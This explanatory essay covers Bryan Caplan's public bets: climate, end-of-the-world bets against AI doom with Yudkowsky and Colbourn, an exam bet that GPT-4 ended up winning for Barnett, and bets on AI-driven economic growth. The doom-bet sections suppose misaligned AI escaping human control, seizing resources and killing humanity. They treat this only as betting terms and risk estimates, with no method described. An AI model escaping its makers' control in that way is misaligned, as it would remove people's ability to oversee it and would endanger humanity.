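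Caplan is on course to lose his 2014 bet with Yoram Bauman, an economist who performs as the Stand-Up Economist. Bauman wins if the average global temperature for 2015–2029 is more than 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014. Bauman gave 3 to 1 odds, staking $1,000 against Caplan's $333.33. He also proposed an "exploding bet", with stakes that double every year until someone gives in, but Caplan declined.

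Stand-Up Economist (2026) reports that temperatures in the first 11 of the bet's 15 years averaged 1.01°C above the 20th-century mean. Caplan needs the 15-year average to stay under 0.68°C, so the next four years would have to average about 0.25°C below the 20th-century mean, or roughly 1.25°C colder than the last 11. Climate scientists had projected warming of 0.2°C a decade. The midpoints of the two periods the bet compares are 15 years apart, so the projection implied a rise of 0.3°C, six times the margin in the bet.

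At 3 to 1, Caplan needed only a 25% chance of winning, so he could take the bet while expecting to lose, and by 2020 he had indicated that he did expect to lose. Even 25% looks too high in hindsight. According to the same reader of Bet On It, Caplan thought climatologists were too confident in their models and that the upward trend might be noise. The reader was less disappointed by the prediction than by Caplan's belief that he had been right in spirit, which fits poorly with an oath to refine or recant.

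Yudkowsky's 2016 point about causal models and surface patterns has held up for the climate, though his own model of AI has been tested far less. The climate bet is the one going badly for Caplan, and it is also the one in which he most clearly backed his scepticism against specialists who understood the mechanism.

### The 2017 bet with Yudkowsky

In 2016, Yudkowsky lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one that the Go program AlphaGo would not beat the champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not win the presidency. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky asked him to bet on whether misaligned AI would destroy the world before 2030.

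Caplan published the terms, which Yudkowsky had written, in January 2017. They required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was "trying to exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning abilities to this end". Yudkowsky explained in the comments that the idea had started as a joke and did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date. But he thought readers might draw conclusions from the fact that survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask of Caplan's luck.

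Someone who expects the world to end gains nothing from an ordinary bet on it, because nobody can collect afterward. The solution, Caplan (2026) writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, is that "the optimist prepays the pessimist". Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 by PayPal, and Yudkowsky can spend it before the bet is settled. If misaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

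The world counts as ended only if AI outside human control is diverting most of the resources in the universe that humanity might have used to things of little human value, and there are no more "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under that person's control, but not if someone who thinks it a great idea builds an AI and turns it loose. If everyone still seems to be here, Yudkowsky cannot refuse to pay by claiming that they are living in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving them.

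These terms heavily favour Caplan. He would still win if an AI killed billions of people, or if it seized permanent control and kept a few thousand alive. A reader, Mark Bahner, noted that even a nuclear war started by AI would not count. Caplan said he would happily have given the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect in that case either.

### The arithmetic of doom

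Money that doubles in 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year. Caplan therefore saw the deal with Yudkowsky as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have turned $100 into $200 without it. He thought rates that high were highly unlikely, but still "vastly more likely" than doomsday.

The odds also imply a break-even chance of doom of about 35%, if money otherwise earns 2% a year after inflation. At that rate, $100 in 2017 grows to $129 in 2030 (100 × 1.02^13). If the chance of doom is *p*, Yudkowsky repays $200 × (1 − *p*) on average, which equals $129 when *p* is about 35%. By this reckoning, the bet favors Yudkowsky if the chance of doom is higher than that and Caplan if it is lower.

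On 21 April 2026, Caplan announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, the first person to accept the terms since Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500 in real terms if the world has not ended by the first bet's 2030 deadline. If Caplan wins, his money will double in about 3.7 years, a return of roughly 20% a year. Assuming a 2% annual return elsewhere, the bet breaks even at a 46% chance of doom by the deadline. That is about 15% a year if the risk is spread evenly, compared with 3% a year in the first bet.

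| Real return on money elsewhere | Break-even chance of doom, 2017 bet | Break-even chance of doom, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | about 0% | 39% |

Caplan calls the second bet a much better deal for him. He adds that believers in doom should think the opposite, because AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

The percentages don't measure what either side believes. Sumner thought that, apart from the publicity, the 2017 bet was just a loan, and he asked whether the end of the world would cancel his mortgage too. Someone who borrowed $100 from a bank in 2017 at 2% real interest would owe $129 in 2030 if the world survived, and would never have to repay it if the world ended. That is better than owing Caplan $200, whatever the chance of doom. Caplan's savings would be as worthless after the end of the world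 as Yudkowsky's promise to pay, so for money he meant to keep until 2030, the bet beats a 2% return. Even someone who thought doom 90% likely could sensibly take Caplan's side with such money.

The break-even figures apply to people who would otherwise spend the money soon and who cannot borrow or lend on better terms. A pessimist who agrees to pay 20% a year above inflation, about what a credit card charges, probably either cannot borrow at a lower rate or wants to make a point in public. Sumner thought making a public point was a perfectly good reason for two prominent intellectuals to bet.

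### Defaults, debts and later dates

Caplan's profit also depends on Yudkowsky paying him. A reader called Sam thought there was a real risk that Yudkowsky would default, and that it was connected to his belief in doom. Ted Sanders thought the main question was whether both men, or their estates, would remember the bet and bother to settle it. The 35% applies here without the complication about loans, because Caplan would still have a bank deposit if Yudkowsky failed to pay. If Caplan could earn 2% elsewhere, he comes out ahead on the first bet if the chance of repayment is above 65%, and on the second if it is above 54%.

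A pessimist can guarantee repayment only by giving up the benefit of the bet. To be sure of having $200 in 2030, Yudkowsky would have had to set aside about $155 in 2017, more than Caplan gave him. Colbourn would have to set aside about $465 after receiving $250. Either would then have less to spend before the predicted end of the world than if he had never bet. If the pessimist instead spends the money and plans to repay it from later income, the optimist has to trust someone who doubts he will have any.

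The stakes are too small to matter much to anyone's finances. Silas Barta, another reader, mocked the idea of signalling sincere beliefs about the weightiest matters by betting trivial sums. In a larger bet on AI, made in August 2026 according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), three people put up $60,000 against $240,000 from two others that US output per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Both sides of that bet can expect to be around to collect. Caplan usually has his streak at stake as well as his money, which partly makes up for the small sums, but the end-of-the-world bets don't put his streak at risk because nobody would be left to record a loss.

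When people find the terms unattractive, Caplan replies that he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that those who took their own view seriously "obviously would". This has some force against anyone who thinks the world will probably end by 2030. If someone puts the chance at 50%, the prospect of never having to repay is like cutting the interest rate on a loan taken out in April 2026 by about 17 percentage points a year. But at 10% the cut is under three points, and there is a 90% chance that the borrower will still have to repay. Many people think a 10% risk of extinction is an emergency, and they can think so without wanting to take on ruinous debt.

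Some people who worry about AI have bet on a boom, which fits their view that AI will become enormously powerful before it becomes fatal. Cowen has challenged people with such worries to make forecasts that others could invest on, and the journalist Matthew Yglesias replied that the advice he gets from them is mostly bullish. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, says he did well by taking their tip to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and would have done well to take a job at Anthropic. Others who worry about AI recommended options that pay off if the stock market rises fast.

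A Caplan win in 2030 would be only weak evidence about extinction risk in the 2040s. Yudkowsky's horizon in 2016 ran to 2056, and Sumner joked under the 2017 post that he didn't expect the world to end until the early 2040s. People who gave doom a 10% chance by 2030 already expected Caplan to win nine times out of ten, so his win should raise the odds of his view over theirs by a factor of only about 1.1. The factor would be ten for people who had given doom a 90% chance.

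The reader called entirelyuseless, who had also argued with Yudkowsky in 2016, described a bet that avoids this problem. In 2008 the reader paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a misaligned superintelligence and it does not destroy the world. The reader therefore cannot win just because AI takes longer than expected. Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky loses on average if the chance of having to pay is above 1%.

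## The exam bet, GPT-4 and the bet on economic growth, 2023 to 2026

Caplan bet on AI's abilities in January 2023 and changed his mind about them within three months, whereas he will learn little from his end-of-the-world bets before 2030. The 2023 bet came from a disagreement with Alex Tabarrok, a fellow economist at George Mason, who had assured him that existing AI could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan tested this claim by giving ChatGPT his fall 2022 midterm in labor economics.

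The midterm had six true-or-false questions, each worth 2 points for the answer and 8 for the explanation, and two short essays worth 20 points each. On Caplan's curve, 60 points out of 100 earned an A, 45 a B, 35 a C and 25 a D. He expected ChatGPT to get a C-, his usual grade for students who repeat slogans without much comprehension. He reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* that it scored 31, a D. He concluded that it imitated a very weak student well, and that enthusiasts had been picking out its best answers.

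Matthew Barnett, who studied trends in AI at the research group Epoch AI, thought a D was amazing progress, since ten years earlier programs could barely handle basic sentences. He challenged Caplan to a bet. In *AI Bet!* (2023), Caplan wrote that he accepted because he takes base rates very seriously, and that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He gave no source for the figure.

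Each man staked $500, and Barnett paid his at the start. By January 30, 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. Barnett wins if the AI earns an A or A- on at least five. Caplan grades the exams by the standard he applies to his students. If Barnett thinks an exam is flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, whose claim Caplan was disputing. Tabarrok can throw out that exam and substitute an earlier one.

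He later wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. By those expectations he had made a very good bet, because if each of the six exams had a 50% chance of an A, the chance of five or more As would be 7 in 64, or 11%.

### GPT-4 takes the exams

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Barnett gave it the same midterm. As he explains in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he allowed one attempt per question, gave no hints and tried to copy Caplan's strict marking. He awarded it 66 points, an A, but was not yet sure the model could win him the bet.

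Collin Gray, a reader of Caplan's blog, then ran the exam again with GPT-4, and Caplan graded the answers. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan reported that GPT-4 scored 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. The largest gain came on an essay about inflation and the minimum wage. ChatGPT had answered that employers would want fewer workers as inflation eroded the minimum wage, and received 6 points out of 20. GPT-4 correctly answered that cheaper labour could mean more jobs, and received 17.

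Both answers to a question about car mechanics scored badly. In the question, the government starts licensing mechanics but the quality of their work does not improve, and the task is to say whether their wages will definitely rise. Caplan's answer is yes, because licensing reduces the supply of mechanics while customers want repairs as much as before, so the remaining mechanics can charge more. ChatGPT answered no and suggested that licensing might increase the supply of mechanics, for which Caplan gave it zero. GPT-4 also answered no in Gray's run. Its answer acknowledged that licensing can restrict supply but added that customers might refuse to pay more for the same quality, and Caplan gave it 3 out of 10.

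In Barnett's run, GPT-4 added that an easily obtained licence might not reduce the number of mechanics much. One of Barnett's readers made the same objection to the official answer, since "definitely" is a strong word. The objection seems sound, but Barnett gave GPT-4's answer only 2 points.

Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his January post, which included the answers. Friends who knew the field assured him that it had no new training data. In Gray's run, GPT-4 also gave the wrong verdict on two statements whose correct verdicts Caplan had published, which suggests that it had not memorised the post.

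To remove the doubt, Caplan had Gray give GPT-4 the midterm for Economics 309, a new course with no earlier exams. The midterm had six short essays worth 15 points each, and an A began at 50. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class, according to *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023). GPT-4 earned full marks on a calculation about a pandemic policy that saves 800,000 life-years but lowers everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year. The loss is 0.01 life-years per person, so the policy does more harm than good in a population above 80 million.

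The grading was never blind, but bias probably doesn't explain the As. Caplan stood to lose money if AI did well, yet he gave GPT-4 a higher mark than Barnett did, who stood to gain. However, they marked different answers. GPT-4 misjudged a statement about credit markets in Gray's run but judged it correctly in Barnett's, so a single attempt is a somewhat noisy measure of its ability.

Some of Caplan's readers complained that the exam tested knowledge of his opinions. One of GPT-4's answers on the Economics 309 exam was that an effective altruist might fund an experiment on universal basic income to gather evidence. Caplan took off points partly because the answer missed what he considered the real purpose, convincing supporters that the policy is misguided. A good score on such a question shows some skill at working out what a professor wants to hear. Caplan's argument in *The Case Against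 Education* implies that grades partly measure this skill in people too.

### Landsburg's exam and the models of 2026

GPT-4 had earned full marks on Caplan's midterm for explaining the economist Steven Landsburg's views on immigration. Landsburg, who teaches at the University of Rochester, gave ChatGPT his own exam in the same week as the Economics 309 test. On 4 April 2023, he reported in *ChatGPT fails economics* (The Big Questions, 2023) that the older model had scored zero out of 90. A reader, John Faben, then submitted the questions to GPT-4, which scored 4, as Landsburg reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023).

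Landsburg took his nine questions from recent finals in a second-year course. In one, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears at the same price. Students had to choose which fruit to buy if they liked both equally and cared about social gain. GPT-4 chose the pear on the grounds that competition is efficient. The correct answer is the apple, because a monopolist charges more than it costs to produce one more apple, while competitive growers charge exactly what it costs to produce one more pear. At equal prices, the apple takes fewer resources to produce.

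| Exam | Model | Who ran it | Who graded it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan's labor economics | ChatGPT | Caplan | Caplan | 31/100 |
| Caplan's labor economics | GPT-4 | Barnett | Barnett | 66/100 |
| Caplan's labor economics | GPT-4 | Gray | Caplan | 73/100 |
| Caplan's Economics 309 | GPT-4 | Gray | Caplan | 74/90 |
| Landsburg's finals | ChatGPT | Landsburg | Landsburg | 0/90 |
| Landsburg's finals | GPT-4 | Faben | Landsburg | 4/90 |

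Landsburg made mistakes as well. He left a fact out of one question and miscalculated a price in his solution, though he said that GPT-4 had missed the economics anyway. These mistakes are too small to explain the gap between 74 and 4. Caplan mostly asked for the main idea and the reasons for it, while Landsburg wrote questions in which the obvious answer is wrong and only a chain of reasoning leads to the right one. GPT-4 was much better at Caplan's kind of question. One of Caplan's readers suggested that GPT-4 hurt its performance by writing "true" or "false" before the explanation, because it had no chance to work out the answer first.

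These scores are now out of date, because developers have since built models that reason at length before answering. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said in October 2026 that if he ran the council today, he would choose current AI systems over 20 staff members who had doctorates or were working toward them. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of 35 did in his time. Many of his friends and former colleagues disagreed.

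Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, told Caplan in 2023 that dismissing GPT was like calling a chess-playing horse unimpressive because it won only three games out of ten. He now expects that no one will ever again need him to prove a theorem. Tabarrok quotes him in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) as saying that the Singularity, the runaway change that futurists have long expected from AI, "has already started". Models this capable would very probably get As on Caplan's midterms.

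Even so, the two men do not appear to have settled the exam bet. Caplan declined to concede in spring 2023 because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, which is about right if GPT-4 had a 90% chance of an A on each exam. By July, he was writing that Barnett "seems likely to beat me", which would be Caplan's first loss. The terms allow Caplan to give the exams before 2029. Barnett has reason to want that because inflation is eroding the value of his winnings and, if either man dies first, Caplan's heirs keep the $500.

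### What changed Caplan's mind, and how far

After the retake, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." After the second exam, he compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who refused to believe in the resurrection until he touched Jesus's wounds. He told the Guardian that GPT-4 had advanced far faster than he expected and that he now thought the economic effects would be bigger and come sooner. But he had expected very little, and in the newspaper's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), he says the effects could be ten times as big as he had thought "and still not be huge".

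He did expect large changes in a few areas. Managerial Econ's *How will AI change Education and Computer Science?* (2023) quotes his prediction that homework would become "optional, or a farce", leaving in-person exams as the only thing that mattered. He also thought AI could drastically reduce employment in computer science over the next two decades.

Caplan could lose the exam bet and still consistently expect slow economic change. A reader of *AI Bet!* joked that studies show little overlap between what AIs do in school and the skills they need on the job. Caplan has long argued the same about people, but employers know from experience what a person's A signals. Software had no such track record in 2023, so an A from GPT-4 was weaker evidence of what it could do in an office.

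Caplan did not change his mind about extinction. He told the Guardian that believers in doom imagine an AI that instantly improves itself to infinite intelligence, and he asked why anyone should expect that when "nothing else has ever been infinite". This is a poor summary of the argument Yudkowsky had given him in 2016, which required machines to become far more capable than people, whether quickly or slowly, but not infinitely intelligent.

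In his case against doom, Caplan again relies on base rates and gives little weight to what is special about AI, as he did in the argument that had just failed. One failure does not refute this method. If 95% of new technologies disappoint, Caplan can say that he happened to bet against one of the other 5%. But another reader of *AI Bet!* had warned him that anyone who reasons this way will miss every transformative technology until it is too obvious to ignore.

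The exam results gave Caplan a reason to raise his estimate of the risk of doom. He had doubted both that AI would become so capable and that capable AI would escape its makers' control, and GPT-4 undermined the first doubt. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives AI a 5% chance of becoming highly capable and, if it does, a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is 0.1%. If the exam results lead that person to raise the first figure to 50%, the combined risk rises to 1%, even though their confidence about control hasn't changed.

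Caplan might reply, as he did about the economy, that ten times very little is still not much. That is reasonable for growth, but a tenfold increase in a small risk of extinction could matter a great deal. The exams are no evidence about whether people can control AI. A program that understands the minimum wage may still be controllable, so Caplan could reasonably keep his second doubt. He was still confident about control in late 2023, and his bet with Greg Colbourn shows that he was still betting against doom in 2026.

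### Two bets against a boom

In July 2023, with the exam bet going badly, Caplan made another bet with Barnett. Barnett wins if real gross world product, the world's total output after inflation, exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043. Caplan (2023), in *Explosive Growth Bet*, staked $2,000 against Barnett's $500, so he needs an 80% chance of winning to break even. They set the stakes in shares of the S&P 500 as of that month because $2,000 will be a trivial sum if Barnett is right. On Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*, 37 forecasters at one point gave Caplan an 84% chance of winning.

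Barnett argues that AI workers can multiply much faster than human ones. People take decades to raise and train, but a company can copy software almost for free and build more computers to run it on. The extra workers would also invent things, including better AI. Growth could therefore accelerate until physical limits stopped it, perhaps at a very high level.

Caplan answers that the real world has hundreds of bottlenecks, and that the political ones are the worst. He asks how output could "more than double in a year" when builders can wait a decade for permits, although the bet requires only 30% growth. He expects regulation to slow AI as it has slowed nuclear power. He also rejects the idea that a clever enough AI could persuade regulators to approve everything, because there is a limit to how persuasive anything can be. A reader replied that countries that refused could be "outcompeted".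 Caplan's argument is stronger if most governments obstruct AI in similar ways than if a few large ones let it build.

Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, covers slower booms and also disasters. They probably made it in 2024 or 2025, since its terms run for 20 years from 2024. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky suspects that AI will dramatically change the world economy but cannot say whether for better or worse. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, real gross world product is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation.

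Karnofsky breaks even on average if his chance of winning, *p*, is one in six, or about 17% (5,000*p* = 1,000(1 − *p*)). Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of 7.2% a year (4^(1/20) ≈ 1.072). The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year. At that rate, it would be only 1.8 times its 2024 size by 2044.

| Growth stays at 3% a year until the end of | Growth then needed each year to quadruple by 2044 |
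|---|---|
| 2024 | 7.2% |
| 2026 | 7.7% |
| 2029 | 8.6% |
| 2034 | 11.5% |
| 2039 | 20.8% |

Even the last row contains no year of 30% growth, so Caplan could lose to Karnofsky and still beat Barnett.

Karnofsky accepts that his side would have lost over every previous 20-year period in history, so the two men disagree only about how much that record should count. The terms don't require AI to cause the change in output. One reader at Bet On It gave Karnofsky about a 10% chance and attributed much of that to war. If AI killed everyone, output would fall by more than half, but Karnofsky could not collect.

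Caplan judges the result, and he must concede if it is even "plausible" that output passed either threshold. He has promised to count production that official statistics miss, including things that AI systems build in outer space for their own purposes. Readers raised the harder problem that if automation made manufactured goods almost free while human services stayed expensive, people could be far better off without official output rising in proportion. Caplan says he will measure output "conceptually", which gives him room to allow for this without specifying for Karnofsky how he would do it.

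### AI and electricity

Caplan expects AI, like electricity and the internet, to take decades to have its full effect. He said there are snags whenever people have to adopt something. He told the Guardian that the first phones date from about 1870 but reliable calls to Europe took another 80 years, and that he remembered using email for years before the backspace key worked.

Many economists agree with him about the timing. Charles Jones, writing in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026, calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and expects its capabilities to keep growing rapidly. But he thinks it will add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026)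 reports that the economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession. If the whole world grew 4% a year until then, it would have to grow about 9% a year for the next 13 years for Karnofsky to win on the boom side.

AI is already a large part of the American economy, but mostly as investment. Wolfers (2026), in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, calls that investment one of the economy's driving forces, but puts the total at only a year or two of ordinary growth. Spending on data centres also raises output even if no one ends up using them productively. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* notes that unemployment has not spiked, which fits either a normal technological transition or the early stages of something much more disruptive.

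None of this is strong evidence for Caplan yet. Karnofsky can still win if no boom has started by 2026, and the early years of a slow revolution would look much like those of a fast one. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups still disagree widely because of their starting beliefs, perhaps more than their beliefs about AI. Some people are willing to bet that a boom will come much sooner. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet on a 15% jump in American output per head by the end of 2033, at odds that imply a 20% chance of it, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Anyone who finds those odds fair should probably prefer Karnofsky's side of the bet with Caplan, which breaks even at a lower probability and allows 11 more years.

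The comparison with electricity is weakest where AI can do the work needed for its own adoption. AI can already write much of the software that businesses need to use it, whereas people had to design the power stations and retrain factory managers to use electricity. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the view that AI will soon automate AI research, quickly become superintelligent, and transform the world far faster than electricity or the internet did. If that view is right, earlier technologies are a poor guide, because people had to make all the improvements to them.

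Furman's example gives some support to both sides. He thinks current systems could replace most of a highly trained staff, which is more than Caplan expected of AI by now. But the suggestion angered many economists, and Furman distinguishes between whether AI could replace people and whether it should. Disputes like that are among the bottlenecks Caplan has in mind. Since his September 2026 essay on effective altruism, Caplan does not appear to have said that he expects the benefits of AI any sooner.
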